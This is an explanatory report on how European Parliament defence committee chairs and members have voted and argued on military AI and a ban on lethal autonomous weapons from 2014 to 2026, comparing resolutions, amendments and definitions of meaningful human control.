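# European Parliament defence committee chairs and members on military AI and autonomous weapons

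## The committee and its three recent chairs

The Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) handles defence policy in the European Parliament. Three members have chaired it since 2014: Anna Fotyga, a Polish conservative, until 2019; Nathalie Loiseau, a French liberal, from 2019 to 2024; and Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, a German liberal, since then. Over the same years, Parliament debated whether the EU should work for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

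### What SEDE and its chair can do

Parliament set SEDE up in 2004 as a subcommittee of its Foreign Affairs Committee. Members voted to upgrade it in December 2024, and the full committee elected its first chair on 27 January 2025, as IEU Monitoring (2025) reported. It grew from 29 members to 43, according to figures in EUobserver's *SEDE* (2024). A subcommittee prepares work for its parent committee, whereas a full committee can amend a proposed law and send its own report to the plenary. SEDE did that in 2026, jointly with the industry committee, for AGILE, a €115 million defence innovation programme.

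The chair presides over meetings, works out the agenda and hearings with the vice-chairs and the political groups' coordinators, and represents the committee to other institutions. After national ambassadors endorsed the AGILE text in July 2026, for instance, the Council presidency wrote to the chairs of SEDE and ITRE; the cover note is the Council of the European Union's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026). But a SEDE report is poor evidence of what its chair thinks, because the chair has only one vote and someone else, the rapporteur, usually drafts the text. The European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026) names two rapporteurs, Tonino Picula and Ivars Ijabs. The rapporteur for the drone resolution of January 2026 was Reinis Pozņaks, a Latvian conservative.

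Members sit in political groups, which are alliances of national parties. The most relevant here are the EPP (centre-right), S&D (centre-left), Renew (liberal, called ALDE until 2019), Greens/EFA, ECR (conservative) and The Left (formerly GUE/NGL). Groups recommend a line on most votes, but members can ignore it. In a roll-call vote, Parliament publishes each member's choice by name, so readers can see whether a member followed the group's line.

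Most of the texts in this debate are resolutions, which state Parliament's opinion and are not binding. The Commission does reply in writing, as in the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on drones* (2026). AGILE, however, is a regulation, which is directly binding law. Parliament decided on it "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal. The plenary approved it on 6 October 2026. National governments then had to adopt it too, and had done so by 12 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms* (2026).

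### The weapons in question

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) have no settled definition. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) defines them as weapons "without meaningful human control over the critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Control is meaningful, roughly, when a person understands the weapon and can intervene well enough to be answerable for the attack.

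A soldier who approves every target has "meaningful human control" by any definition. But a commander might send out a drone with orders to hit any tank it finds in one valley within the next hour. The commander has then chosen the place, the time and the type of target, while the drone picks the individual tank. People who agree on the phrase can still disagree about whether that is enough control. Parliament defined autonomous weapons broadly. According to the summary carried by Parltrack (2018), a site that tracks the institution's files, they range from missiles capable of selective targeting to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight.

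Military AI covers much more than LAWS. Parliament's research service lists logistics, reconnaissance, cyber operations and intelligence analysis among its uses (EPRS, 2025). A politician can want far more of all these and still want a ban on LAWS, so praise for defence innovation is not a position on autonomous weapons.

### Anna Fotyga, 2014 to 2019

Fotyga, a former Polish foreign minister, sat with the ECR group. She chaired the committee when Parliament voted on 12 September 2018 for a resolution asking EU governments to agree a common position that would keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons.

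Fotyga abstained, and the European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2018) lists 60 other ECR members as abstaining, nine as voting in favour and none as voting against. Parliament lets members correct their votes afterwards. Three GUE/NGL members who had abstained did this to record their support, but Fotyga made no correction.

It is hard to infer much from her abstention. Abstentions do not count towards the majority, so hers neither helped nor hindered the resolution, and nearly her whole group also abstained. She was willing to vote differently from most of ECR on other matters. Three minutes later, Fotyga and 18 other ECR members abstained on a report by the German Christian Democrat Elmar Brok, while 40 voted in favour and 12 against. She stayed with the majority of the group on autonomous weapons, but it is unclear from the roll call whether she did so out of conviction, out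 of loyalty or because she disliked a particular paragraph.

ECR was also not among the groups that tabled the resolution, which were the EPP, S&D, ALDE, Greens/EFA, GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. The joint text followed seven separate motions, and Parltrack lists one under Charles Tannock, an ECR member. ECR therefore probably proposed its own wording and stayed out of the compromise, which would make its abstention look less like indifference to the subject. This applies to the group rather than to Fotyga herself, who does not appear in the file as a signatory of any motion or as a speaker.

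The file contains no statement by her on autonomous weapons, only her abstention. She may have discussed the subject elsewhere, for example in the Polish press.

### Nathalie Loiseau, 2019 to 2024

Loiseau had no vote in 2018, when she was France's minister for European affairs. She held that post from 2017 to 2019, according to her biography for the European Defence Agency's annual conference (EDA, 2023). The "Loiseau" listed in the roll call as voting against the resolution was a member of the far-right ENF group with the same surname.

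She went into much more detail on military AI than the other two chairs did in their public remarks. That detail is in Parltrack's *13 Amendments of Nathalie LOISEAU related to 2020/2012(INL)*, which lists the changes she proposed to a draft opinion. The 2020 procedure concerned an ethical framework for AI and robotics and was separate from the one that led to the January 2021 resolution on military AI. Four of the amendments are new paragraphs, so their wording is clearly hers. The other nine alter existing paragraphs, and Parltrack runs the deleted and inserted words together, so readers have to infer from the grammar which are which.

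The amendment most directly relevant to autonomous weapons is one of those nine. The draft seems to have required a "human-in-the-loop" for the command and control of AI-enabled systems. Loiseau's version seems to replace this with effective human control "following a human-on-the-loop principle at the military leadership level".

With a human in the loop, an air-defence battery that finds an incoming object cannot fire until an operator approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the battery may fire by itself while someone supervises and can call it off. The second arrangement is faster, but it depends on the supervisor noticing a mistake in time. Loiseau's wording also places the supervision with military leaders rather than the operator at the console. The same paragraph says that commanders must be able to take full responsibility and exercise judgment before lethal action, so she was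 not proposing to remove people from the decision. Still, a commander can take responsibility for an operation without approving each target in it. Her wording would be too weak for someone who thinks meaningful human control requires a decision about every attack, though someone who thinks supervision is enough could accept it.

Another amendment would have AI systems operate within a mission framework that human command defines and assigns, with a capacity to disengage or deactivate any system that goes beyond the framework or takes escalatory or unintended action. This would limit autonomy, and it is fairly demanding technically, because such behaviour has to be detected before it can be stopped. The amendment does not specify how much a system may decide within the framework.

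One of the new paragraphs welcomes the 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states endorsed in 2019 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss the subject. Loiseau described them as principles for the "development and use" of such systems. That wording fits regulation rather than a ban, although a supporter of a ban could also have welcomed the principles as a first step. Another amendment refers to the treaty's expert group and to an international framework to contain the technology's risks and prevent its malicious use.

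She also appears to have changed who would regulate. The draft referred to a Union framework for AI in defence, while her text refers to a framework of the EU's member states. The change would have left more of the rule-writing to national governments, which guard their powers over defence closely.

Much of the rest is about capability. Loiseau wanted the paragraph on technical standards to begin with a reminder that most military powers were already investing in military AI and that the EU must not lag behind. In her new paragraphs, she describes AI as dual-use technology with promise for Europe's competitiveness and strategic autonomy, asks for more investment, and calls on the EU to phase out supply chains that make it dependent on others. In one, she urges closer cooperation with leading companies, arguing that most AI research happens in the private sector.

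None of the thirteen amendments proposes or opposes a ban on LAWS. Together they put her closer to supervised use than to prohibition, at least in 2020, but amendments are negotiating positions, and members often ask for more or less than they want.

Loiseau's vote on the January 2021 resolution, in which Parliament called for an EU strategy to prohibit LAWS, would be a better test. Parliament adopted the resolution by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives only these totals, which don't show how Loiseau voted. A guess would be unreliable because the margin was narrow and the resolution also covered civilian AI.

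After giving up the chair, Loiseau stayed on SEDE as Renew's coordinator. When the full committee first met in January 2025, she welcomed it as a step towards a European defence union and did not mention autonomous weapons.

### Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, since 2024

Strack-Zimmermann, of the German Free Democrats, chaired the Bundestag's defence committee before she moved to Brussels. She took over SEDE while it was still a subcommittee, and the new full committee elected her chair by acclamation in January 2025.

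Her stated priorities are Ukraine, European rearmament and the committee's own powers. She told EUobserver in October 2024 that Europe was living in "a different world" from that of the previous election, and that a European Defence Union should be the long-term goal. In the same interview she conceded that a joint force would be difficult because defence policy "is a core competence of the member states". On her election in January 2025 she promised that SEDE would be both a supervisory body and a driving force. Renew's version of her remarks that day, which IEU Monitoring also carried, adds a phrase about investing in "the technological edge in the defence sector", which is about the closest she came to mentioning AI.

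In *Welcome Words*, her introduction on SEDE's official page, Strack-Zimmermann gives a longer agenda that includes the EU's defence industry strategy, the ReArm Europe spending plan, cyber-attacks, sabotage and foreign interference in elections. She mentions neither AI nor autonomous weapons. The introduction is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission shows at most that they were not among the few subjects she chose to put first.

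She was more pointed about speed. After negotiators reached a deal on AGILE in July 2026, Eunews (2026) quoted her as saying that "Europe cannot afford to be slow when the threat is quick". She welcomed the fact that the agreement came only four months after the Commission's proposal, and said it would shorten the path from innovation to deployment. She clearly supported getting new military technology to armed forces quickly, but in these remarks she did not address which decisions that technology should be allowed to make.

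She takes no position on LAWS in any of these statements. Her remarks at SEDE's workshop on human control that same month would be better evidence of her view, as would anything she said about armed drones or autonomy in the Bundestag. What she said in either place has yet to be established.

Her votes on the two main texts of her time as chair are not established either. Parliament adopted the drone resolution on 22 January 2026 by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Drones and new systems of warfare* lists 63 Renew members in favour, one abstaining, none against and 11 not voting. Strack-Zimmermann and Loiseau both belong to Renew, so neither can have voted against, but either could have been among the 12 who abstained or did not vote.

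Parliament's plenary approved AGILE in October 2026 by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The article gives no names, so it does not show how Strack-Zimmermann voted or whether she was in the chamber. She had publicly praised the deal less than three months earlier, and a vote against it would have been a surprise.

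## Members who call for a ban

The push for a ban on autonomous weapons came mainly from the Greens/EFA group, and none of SEDE's three chairs led it. In 2018 it came particularly from two of the group's members: Reinhard Bütikofer of Germany, who spoke for the group in plenary, and Bodil Valero of Sweden, its security policy spokesperson. According to the Greens/EFA press release *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots*, published the day before the September 2018 vote, the group put the subject on the agenda after pressing the other groups for months to agree to a debate and a resolution.

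Social Democrats, liberals and members of the Left also spoke against such weapons on 11 September 2018, and some were more specific than the Greens. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018) records their speeches.

### The arguments

Valero argued on moral grounds that people should never hand machines "the power to decide over life and death". Fabio Massimo Castaldo, of Italy's Five Star Movement, agreed that no algorithm or robot could make that decision. Sabine Lösing, a German member of the Left, objected that these weapons would kill people without a court judgment, but the same objection would apply to soldiers.

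Valero's version of the objection doesn't depend on machines being inaccurate. *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that the US and Russia have both argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Someone who agrees with Valero can accept that and still object, because she opposes letting machines decide, however well they do it. It is harder to say when the machine is deciding, as with the drone sent to look for tanks in one valley.

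Castaldo also worried about accountability, since it would be difficult to identify the person truly responsible for a crime against innocent people. Norica Nicolai, a Romanian liberal, warned that a lack of moral and legal responsibility could lead to chaos and abuse. Suppose a drone destroys a bus that its software has mistaken for a troop carrier. The commander, the programmers and the manufacturer all contributed, but none of them chose to attack a bus. The commander ordered a search of the area but never saw the bus, the programmers wrote the recognition software years earlier, and the manufacturer met the army's specification.

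Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told members that states and human beings "remain responsible and accountable" even when they use autonomous weapons. Even under that principle, a court would have to find a person who knew enough to be guilty. But the accountability argument supports strict regulation about as well as it supports a ban. A law that made commanders liable for whatever their drones attacked would address much of Castaldo's concern, if commanders could roughly predict what the drones would do.

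Arne Lietz, a German Social Democrat, said that states must agree on a rule before companies produced and exported autonomous weapons and armies used them. He cited the international ban on chemical weapons as both a warning and an encouragement. Bütikofer said that the use of autonomous weapons "could most probably not be limited just to state actors". Lösing expected a new arms race and a lower threshold for military intervention. Clapp reports a similar concern that a government may find it politically easier to use force if it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

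This argument is more dated than the others. In 2018 Neena Gill, a British Labour member, told Parliament that fully autonomous lethal weapons were "not fully operational yet". In April 2025, Clapp described the war in Ukraine as the first international conflict in which both sides had actively developed and deployed AI for military purposes. This suggests that a ban would now be harder to get, because armies are reluctant to give up technology that they already find useful in combat. It does not show that Lietz's deadline has passed, because military AI is a much broader category than weapons without human control.

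The supporters had not settled what a ban would cover. Eugen Freund, an Austrian Social Democrat, pointed out that some systems on the market could already track and destroy incoming missiles without human intervention. He was more worried about future drones that would decide on their own whether to destroy a target. Freund asked for rules against uncontrolled use and for human responsibility whenever anyone uses a weapon, which is less than a ban. Gill asked Mogherini what type and degree of human control the EU had in mind. Mogherini answered that the definition of lethal autonomous weapons was "not fully clear yet".

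Parliament's resolution left this unclear. It counted missiles capable of selective targeting as autonomous weapons but also stated, according to the European Parliament summary, that EU forces operated no LAWS. Both statements can be true only if European forces had no such missiles, or if "selective targeting" means something narrower than it seems to.

### Who kept returning to the subject

The Greens' campaign began before Valero and Bütikofer joined it. In February 2014 Tarja Cronberg, then the group's spokesperson on security and defence, called for an end to research and development on "fully automatic weapons which kill without human intervention", according to Greens/EFA's *Armed drones*. Barbara Lochbihler, another Green, welcomed the resolution that Parliament passed that month. She chaired the human rights subcommittee at the time, according to HuffPost UK's *'Illegal' Drone Strikes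 Condemned In Landslide Vote By European Politicians*. In 2018 she signed the Greens' motion on autonomous weapons alongside Bütikofer and Valero.

Ana Gomes, a Portuguese Socialist, spoke for the S&D group in the 2018 debate. She asked for a binding common position that would clearly prohibit the development of lethal autonomous weapons. She said Britain and France had been reluctant to join a concerted European process, and she wanted the EU's diplomatic service to exercise political control over their Taranis and Neuron drone projects.

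Cronberg and Valero were their group's defence spokespeople, so they probably sat on SEDE, though the role doesn't prove it. The record of the 2018 debate gives each speaker's political group but not their committees, so it doesn't show which of the others sat on SEDE.

In 2026 the members associated with the call for a ban are Catarina Vieira of the Greens/EFA and Lynn Boylan of The Left. They belong to the same two political families as Bütikofer and Lösing. It is not yet clear exactly what each has proposed or whether either sits on SEDE.

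### From a clause to a resolution

The vote totals for the three best-known texts come from the European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), the 2018 summary, and the procedure file for Parliament's 2021 report, *Artificial intelligence*.

| Adopted | Subject | Written by | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2014 | Armed drones | Five political groups | 534 | 49 | 10 | 90% |
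| 12 September 2018 | Autonomous weapons | Six political groups | 566 | 47 | 73 | 83% |
| 20 January 2021 | Civil and military AI | Legal Affairs Committee | 364 | 274 | 52 | 53% |

The defence committee (SEDE) wrote none of these resolutions. In 2014 and 2018, political groups tabled the text directly, without a committee report. The EPP, S&D, ALDE, Greens/EFA and GUE/NGL did so in 2014, and the EFDD joined them in 2018.

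The 2014 resolution was mostly about drone strikes and targeted killings. One of its demands was that EU governments and the EU's foreign policy chief "ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons". *European Parliament resolution on killer robots a first*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, credits the Greens with sponsoring the text. The 534 votes for the resolution are weak evidence of support for the ban, since a member who cared only about American strikes in Yemen and Pakistan had ample reason to vote in favour.

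Parliament repeated the demand several times over the next four years, usually in longer texts on other subjects. The Greens' motion for the 2018 debate, *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), cites a recommendation on the UN General Assembly from July 2016 and a human rights resolution from December 2017. In July 2018, Parliament asked for a ban again in its next set of recommendations for the General Assembly, using language that the Greens had proposed. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*, the vote was 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions. That text also covered much more than weapons, so the lower total doesn't mean that support for a ban had fallen, and 566 members voted for a ban two months later.

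The September 2018 resolution is the best measure of support because it was the first of these texts solely about autonomous weapons. It called on Mogherini and EU governments to urgently adopt, before a UN meeting in November, a common position that would ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment". It also urged them to "work towards the start of international negotiations on a legally binding instrument" prohibiting LAWS, as quoted in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018). Parliament wanted the EU to speak with one voice in international talks and to prevent the production of weapons that lack human control over choosing and attacking targets. It also said it would seek to exclude such weapons from EU defence funding.

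This is more cautious in one respect than the 2014 clause, which called for governments to ban the weapons, not just to work towards starting talks on a ban. It also seems to go a little less far than the Greens wanted. Bütikofer and colleagues had proposed preventing research into weapons without human control, as well as their development and production. Parliament's press release on the adopted text, which Scoop republished, mentions development and production but not research. Dropping research would have made the compromise easier to accept for members who feared for civilian AI, because the same work on image recognition can be used to help cars avoid pedestrians and to help drones find people.

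Most of Parliament kept to the compromise. In the roll-call vote, 61 of the 73 abstentions came from ECR members.

### Why the 2021 vote was so much closer

Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right ID group, was rapporteur for the 2021 report. The Legal Affairs Committee was responsible for it and approved it on 10 December 2020. Urmas Paet, an Estonian liberal, drafted the Foreign Affairs Committee's opinion, and the committees for the internal market, transport and civil liberties also sent opinions. SEDE, then a subcommittee of Foreign Affairs, does not appear in the procedure file.

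In *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*, Tigner's news story for the defence publisher Janes, Lebreton says that AI "must always remain a tool used only to assist decision-making" or to help people act, and that human operators must be able to correct or disable it. These remarks call for human control but not for a ban. The Parliament's report itself does call for a prohibition of LAWS. Tigner describes its adoption as overwhelming, although the vote was 364 to 274.

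The report's breadth probably explains part of the drop. It also dealt with courts, health care, transport, facial recognition and social scoring, so a member could have voted against it for reasons unrelated to weapons. Some members may have been unwilling to support a far-right rapporteur, whatever he wrote. That can't have been true of everyone, though, because the EPP, S&D, Renew, Greens/EFA and ECR had all appointed shadow rapporteurs, who follow a report and negotiate over it for their groups. The procedure file lists none for the Left.

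Supporters of a ban also had reason to dislike the text. It insisted on an EU-wide strategy against LAWS and a ban on "killer robots", but it also said that LAWS should meet minimum requirements, that armies should use them only as a last resort, and that they were lawful only under strict human control. Under Parliament's 2018 definition, LAWS are weapons without meaningful human control, so a LAWS under strict human control is a contradiction. Rules on when armies may use LAWS also conflict with a ban on them.

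On the most charitable reading, the report used the term loosely and would ban weapons that nobody controls and restrict highly autonomous weapons that somebody controls. This policy is coherent, and many supporters of a ban could accept it. But a government at war can easily persuade itself that it has reached the last resort, so anyone who wanted a flat prohibition would have seen the phrase "last resort" as a loophole.

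The committee's version was apparently even weaker. According to the procedure file's summary, it refers to Parliament's earlier calls for a prohibition and then states that LAWS should be a last resort and under human control. The new demand for an EU-wide strategy and a ban, and the word "strict", appear only in the summary of the plenary text. Summaries leave things out, so this is not conclusive. If members did add the ban in plenary, they may have lost the votes of some who thought it went too far, without winning over those who objected to "last resort".

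*Artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels defence news site B2, called Parliament's position firm but "still considered too weak for some". It is unclear whether those critics included members who voted against the report. A breakdown by name would help to settle this, especially if it showed many Greens and members of the Left among the 274. The totals alone could reflect a revolt by supporters of a ban, opposition from the centre-right, or both, so they are poor evidence that support for a ban fell by 200 votes in just over two years.

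### Can a resolution achieve anything?

The main objections to these calls for a ban are that Parliament's resolutions aren't binding and that the states most likely to build these weapons won't sign a treaty against them. Anna Fotyga, SEDE's chair at the time, made the second point when she spoke for ECR in the 2018 debate. (Parltrack's list of speakers omits her.) She said independent experts and NATO representatives had recently told SEDE that no Western democracy had a lethal weapon that operated without even remote control. She argued that the threat came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which tend not to obey international law, and that a ban could become a tool of international manipulation. She abstained when Parliament voted the next day.

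The diplomatic record largely supports her doubts about who would sign. Conn lists the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel as the strongest opponents of a ban at the UN talks in August 2018. Three of those four are democracies, which fits poorly with Fotyga's argument. China says it supports a ban on use but not on development, and Clapp notes that China defines the weapons so narrowly that many think international law would already forbid them.

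EU governments also disagreed among themselves. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding treaty, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration, which Germany saw as an interim step and France as the end goal. The Netherlands did not support new international law, Ireland thought it premature to negotiate any, and Italy suggested that existing rules could deal with the concerns. These governments would have had to resolve their differences to adopt the common position that Parliament wanted within two months.

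Mogherini sympathised with the members' aims but warned that settling on a forum before agreeing on the substance could produce "an empty instrument that is not supported by the most relevant actors". She preferred to define human control first and hoped that agreement on a legal form would follow. The risk is that any government opposed to a treaty can prolong the discussion of definitions indefinitely.

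Supporters replied that resolutions work by building pressure. Daan Kayser of PAX told Conn that Parliament's vote would "add to the momentum toward the next step". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped organise open letters against the weapons, said the world could not let a few nations "hold the world hostage". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots predicted calls for a treaty would soon become "too numerous and widespread for states to ignore". Greens/EFA counted 26 governments in favour of a ban in 2018.

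On the campaign's own terms, the prediction of "soon" was wrong. Nearly seven years later, Clapp still found no unified international framework for military AI, and countries at the UN talks were still struggling to reach consensus. Pressure of this kind can take decades, so it's too early to say that it has failed.

Bütikofer's answer was different and didn't depend on Washington or Moscow. He argued that as the EU took on more responsibility for security, it should show its citizens and others that it would act "according to our own principles". On that view, a European commitment would be worth having even if nobody else followed. Fotyga's evidence can support this argument, because if no Western democracy had the weapons, Europe would have lost little by giving them up in 2018. She could fairly respond that the loss would come later, when an adversary had them and Europe did not.

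The Greens have also pursued the aim through the EU budget, where Parliament helps write binding law. In a 2026 press release headline, the Greens/EFA group presented the defence programme AGILE as a boost to EU sovereignty, with a limit on what lethal technology the money could pay for. The group that began the campaign for a ban was by then willing to promote such a programme, at least with that limit.

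## Members who resist or narrow a ban

The centre-right EPP made the fullest statement of the sceptics' case a week before the September 2018 vote. *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018) was the text the group would have liked Parliament to adopt. Its 11 signatories included Michael Gahler, Elmar Brok and David McAllister, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, SEDE's parent committee at the time.

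They wrote that people remain accountable for decisions about life and death, and they asked EU governments for a common position with provisions on meaningful human control, but they did not ask for a ban. They also warned that Europe could lose its technological edge, and possible advantages on future battlefields, if it adopted "too many self-imposed restrictions" and other major powers did not accept similar rules.

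### Why restraint might backfire

The signatories gave this warning one sentence and no evidence. A sceptic can make the argument a good deal stronger.

EU governments that promise not to use a weapon will mostly keep the promise, because courts, opposition parties and newspapers would challenge them if they broke it. Some other governments face much less of that pressure. In 2018 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as moving closer to autonomous weapons (Psaledakis 2018, Euronews).

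A treaty might not help much, because autonomy depends largely on software. Inspectors can count missiles or look for a chemical plant, but a drone that needs an operator's approval and one that doesn't can be the same aircraft with different settings. A government could sign the treaty, keep the software in reserve and switch it on early in a war. Gahler and colleagues did not make this point, though it is probably the best support for their warning.

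The disadvantage could also be large. Jamming the radio link can stop a drone that waits for approval, but not one that picks its own targets. If only one side refrains from using the second kind, its soldiers will still face the other side's autonomous weapons.

This is a good argument against Europe renouncing the weapons alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that the other powers also sign and that inspectors could somehow enforce. The EPP members objected only to "too many" restrictions and did not say how many that would be. The list of states also does not cleanly separate Europe from its rivals, since the UK was still an EU member in 2018.

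### What the EPP would have counted as autonomous

The EPP motion's definition is very narrow. A lethal weapon would count as autonomous only if its makers had deliberately built it so that it could, without human involvement, rewrite its own logic, abandon its assigned task and change its rules of engagement. The definition joins these abilities with "and", so a weapon would need all three.

Hardly any army would want a weapon that could disregard orders, because it would endanger its owner as well as the enemy. The signatories could therefore say that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist, and a ban on them would barely have restricted European forces.

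That makes the warning about losing an advantage puzzling, because restricting a weapon nobody wants can't put anybody at a disadvantage. Perhaps the signatories included the narrow definition in case governments agreed on a rule, and the warning in case that rule was broader than the definition.

The US Department of Defense used a much wider definition. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article on the US Air Force's Air University site, traces the most common definition to a 2012 directive from the department. A weapon is fully autonomous under the directive if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department could use a wide definition because the directive did not ban the weapons it covered.

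The EPP members also exempted weapons designed to defend platforms, forces and populations against fast-moving threats such as missiles, munitions and aircraft. The case for this is strong, because a warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and doing so usually kills nobody. Attacking a crewed plane could kill people, so the signatories added that human operators should decide on such attacks. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a defensive system that also fired back at the launcher and its crew.

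### What each side gave up

The EPP then co-sponsored a joint text with the Greens and four other groups. The table compares the EPP's motion, the rival motion from Bütikofer and colleagues, and the adopted resolution, which is drawn from Parltrack's summary and Conn's quotations.

| Point | EPP motion | Greens' motion | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons concerned | Able to change their own logic, tasking and rules of engagement | No formal definition; the ban would cover weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human intervention | No meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
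| Current state | Fully autonomous lethal weapons do not yet exist | Countries and companies are reportedly developing weapons with autonomous functions | Countries and companies are reportedly developing LAWS |
| EU common position | No deadline; provisions on human control over lethal force | Before November 2018; human control over critical functions during deployment | Before November 2018; human control over critical functions, "including during deployment" |
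| Prohibition | None | Work for an international ban | Work towards the start of talks on a binding prohibition |
| EU defence money | No restriction | Extend Parliament's March 2018 position to later programmes | Willingness to take a similar position on later programmes |

The Greens got more of what they wanted. The adopted definition is close to the wording of their ban clause, and the deadline, the phrase about deployment and the paragraph on defence money match their motion. They gave up on preventing research and accepted a call for talks rather than for a ban. They had also written that the weapons could set off an unprecedented arms race. Parltrack's summary mentions an arms race only in connection with an open letter in which 116 company founders asked governments to prevent one.

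The EPP gave up its definition and accepted a call for a prohibition, which its own motion did not contain. It also seems to have lost the warning about self-imposed restrictions and a paragraph on training the operators of "future autonomous weapon systems", which assumed that such systems would exist. It kept, almost word for word, its statement that human involvement is central to lethal decisions. It also kept the statement that EU forces operated no LAWS, but apparently not the claim that their allies had none.

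It is less clear whether the exemption for defensive systems survived. Parltrack's summary doesn't mention it, but a short summary could have left it out, and in the EPP motion the exemption came straight after the statement about EU forces. If it survived, it would help explain how Parliament could count some missiles as LAWS and still say that EU forces operated none. The exemption would cover air-defence missiles, but a missile that picked out a ship to attack would still be hard to reconcile with that statement.

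The EPP could sponsor most of this without contradicting its opposition to self-imposed restrictions, since a treaty that rivals also sign would bind them too, and the call for talks is non-binding. The paragraph on defence money fits less well because Europe would be imposing that limit on itself.

### A drone that loses its radio link

An example makes the difference between the definitions easier to see. It is an illustration and does not describe a real incident.

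An operator sends a drone over a ten-kilometre stretch of front to attack tanks. Normally the operator watches the camera feed and confirms each target. When enemy jamming cuts the radio link, the software continues the search without the operator. Four minutes later it classifies a vehicle as a tank, and the drone dives at it.

Under the EPP's definition, this drone is not autonomous because it meets none of the three conditions. Its software runs as the programmers wrote it, its task is still the one the operator set, and its rules of engagement have not changed since take-off. The EPP would presumably have called it "automated", a category that the motion excludes from LAWS.

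But the drone isn't under meaningful human control either, by the EPP's own standard. The motion treats control as meaningful if the operator can change the weapon's task or terminate an engagement, and with the link down the operator can do neither. So under the EPP's two definitions, a weapon can be outside human control without counting as autonomous. The signatories did want provisions on human control over lethal force, which could have covered the drone without classifying it as a LAWS.

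Under the adopted definition, the drone probably becomes a LAWS when the link drops. Parliament's test is control over the selection of individual targets, and the operator chose only a type of target and an area. The words "including during deployment" suggest that this isn't enough control, but "meaningful" is so vague that the point is open to dispute, as with the drone in the valley.

If the software were changed so that the drone flew home whenever it lost contact, the drone would not be a LAWS under either definition. But it would also be useless against an enemy with a good jammer.

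### The sceptics in the chamber

Bogdan Zdrojewski, a Polish signatory of the motion, spoke for the EPP in the debate on 11 September. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, he said that regulation must not end up blocking work on autonomous weapons, because that would harm Europeans' security. He also said that such weapons must be subject to human control and that the law must leave no doubt about who is responsible for their use.

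A day later, Parliament adopted a text that his group had sponsored, which called for talks on prohibiting LAWS. The two positions are compatible if he wanted to keep developing only weapons that people control, which seems to be what he meant. But supporters of a ban use "autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that people don't control. Zdrojewski thought the definition was settled. He listed a good definition as the first of three goals and said that Parliament had one.

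Gahler was milder in the chamber than in writing. He called killer robots frightening and said that weapons must not become independent and endanger humanity. He supported Mogherini's work with experts and hoped that a common position would bring legal certainty. He mentioned neither a technological edge nor self-imposed restrictions. His worry still fits the definition in his motion, because a weapon that becomes independent escapes its instructions, while the drone in the example follows them to the end.

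Fotyga was the only ECR member to speak. Gahler and colleagues had feared that rivals would ignore a rule, and her warning about manipulation suggests that someone might also exploit one. She did not explain how, but a government might sign a treaty, use it to denounce European weapons projects and quietly continue its own.

None of the three argued that a machine should make the decision to kill.

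### Pozņaks and the drone resolution

Russia's war in Ukraine had changed the debate by the time SEDE wrote its own report on drones. The committee adopted ECR rapporteur Reinis Pozņaks's report by 31 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions, according to the ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*. He said there that "drones and autonomous systems have fundamentally changed the nature of conflict" and that European security could not rest on "bureaucratic comfort zones". After the plenary vote in January 2026, he said in the ECR Group's *Europe must accelerate drone and counter-drone production to restore deterrence* that any aggression against Europe would most likely rely on mass drone attacks.

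He clearly prioritises capability. But he mentions neither a ban nor human control over targeting in the two statements, so they are not evidence that he opposes either.

The resolution, *Drones and new systems of warfare*, has 327 paragraphs, most of them about production, procurement, training and cooperation with Ukraine. In paragraph 180, Parliament asks governments to ensure that international law and "a human-in-the-loop principle" strictly govern new weapons, including drones with autonomous capabilities, so that people keep meaningful control over lethal force. Read literally, this is stricter than both the EPP's 2018 motion, under which an operator who could call off an attack had enough control, and the human-on-the-loop wording that Nathalie Loiseau proposed in 2020. Under this wording, a drone that lost its link to its operator could not attack, because nobody could approve the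 target.

Other paragraphs are hard to reconcile with that one. Parliament recalled Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, and the technology that let the drones "autonomously identify and engage military targets". In the same paragraph it encouraged EU funding for AI-based "autonomous operation and navigation". A person can still approve the strike when a drone navigates by itself, but "operation" could mean almost anything. Parliament also wanted swarm autonomy in Europe's defence industry and said that operators needed places to train in autonomous targeting. It wanted drone funding to depend "exclusively" on efficiency, security, resilience and operational performance, which on its face excludes any condition about human control.

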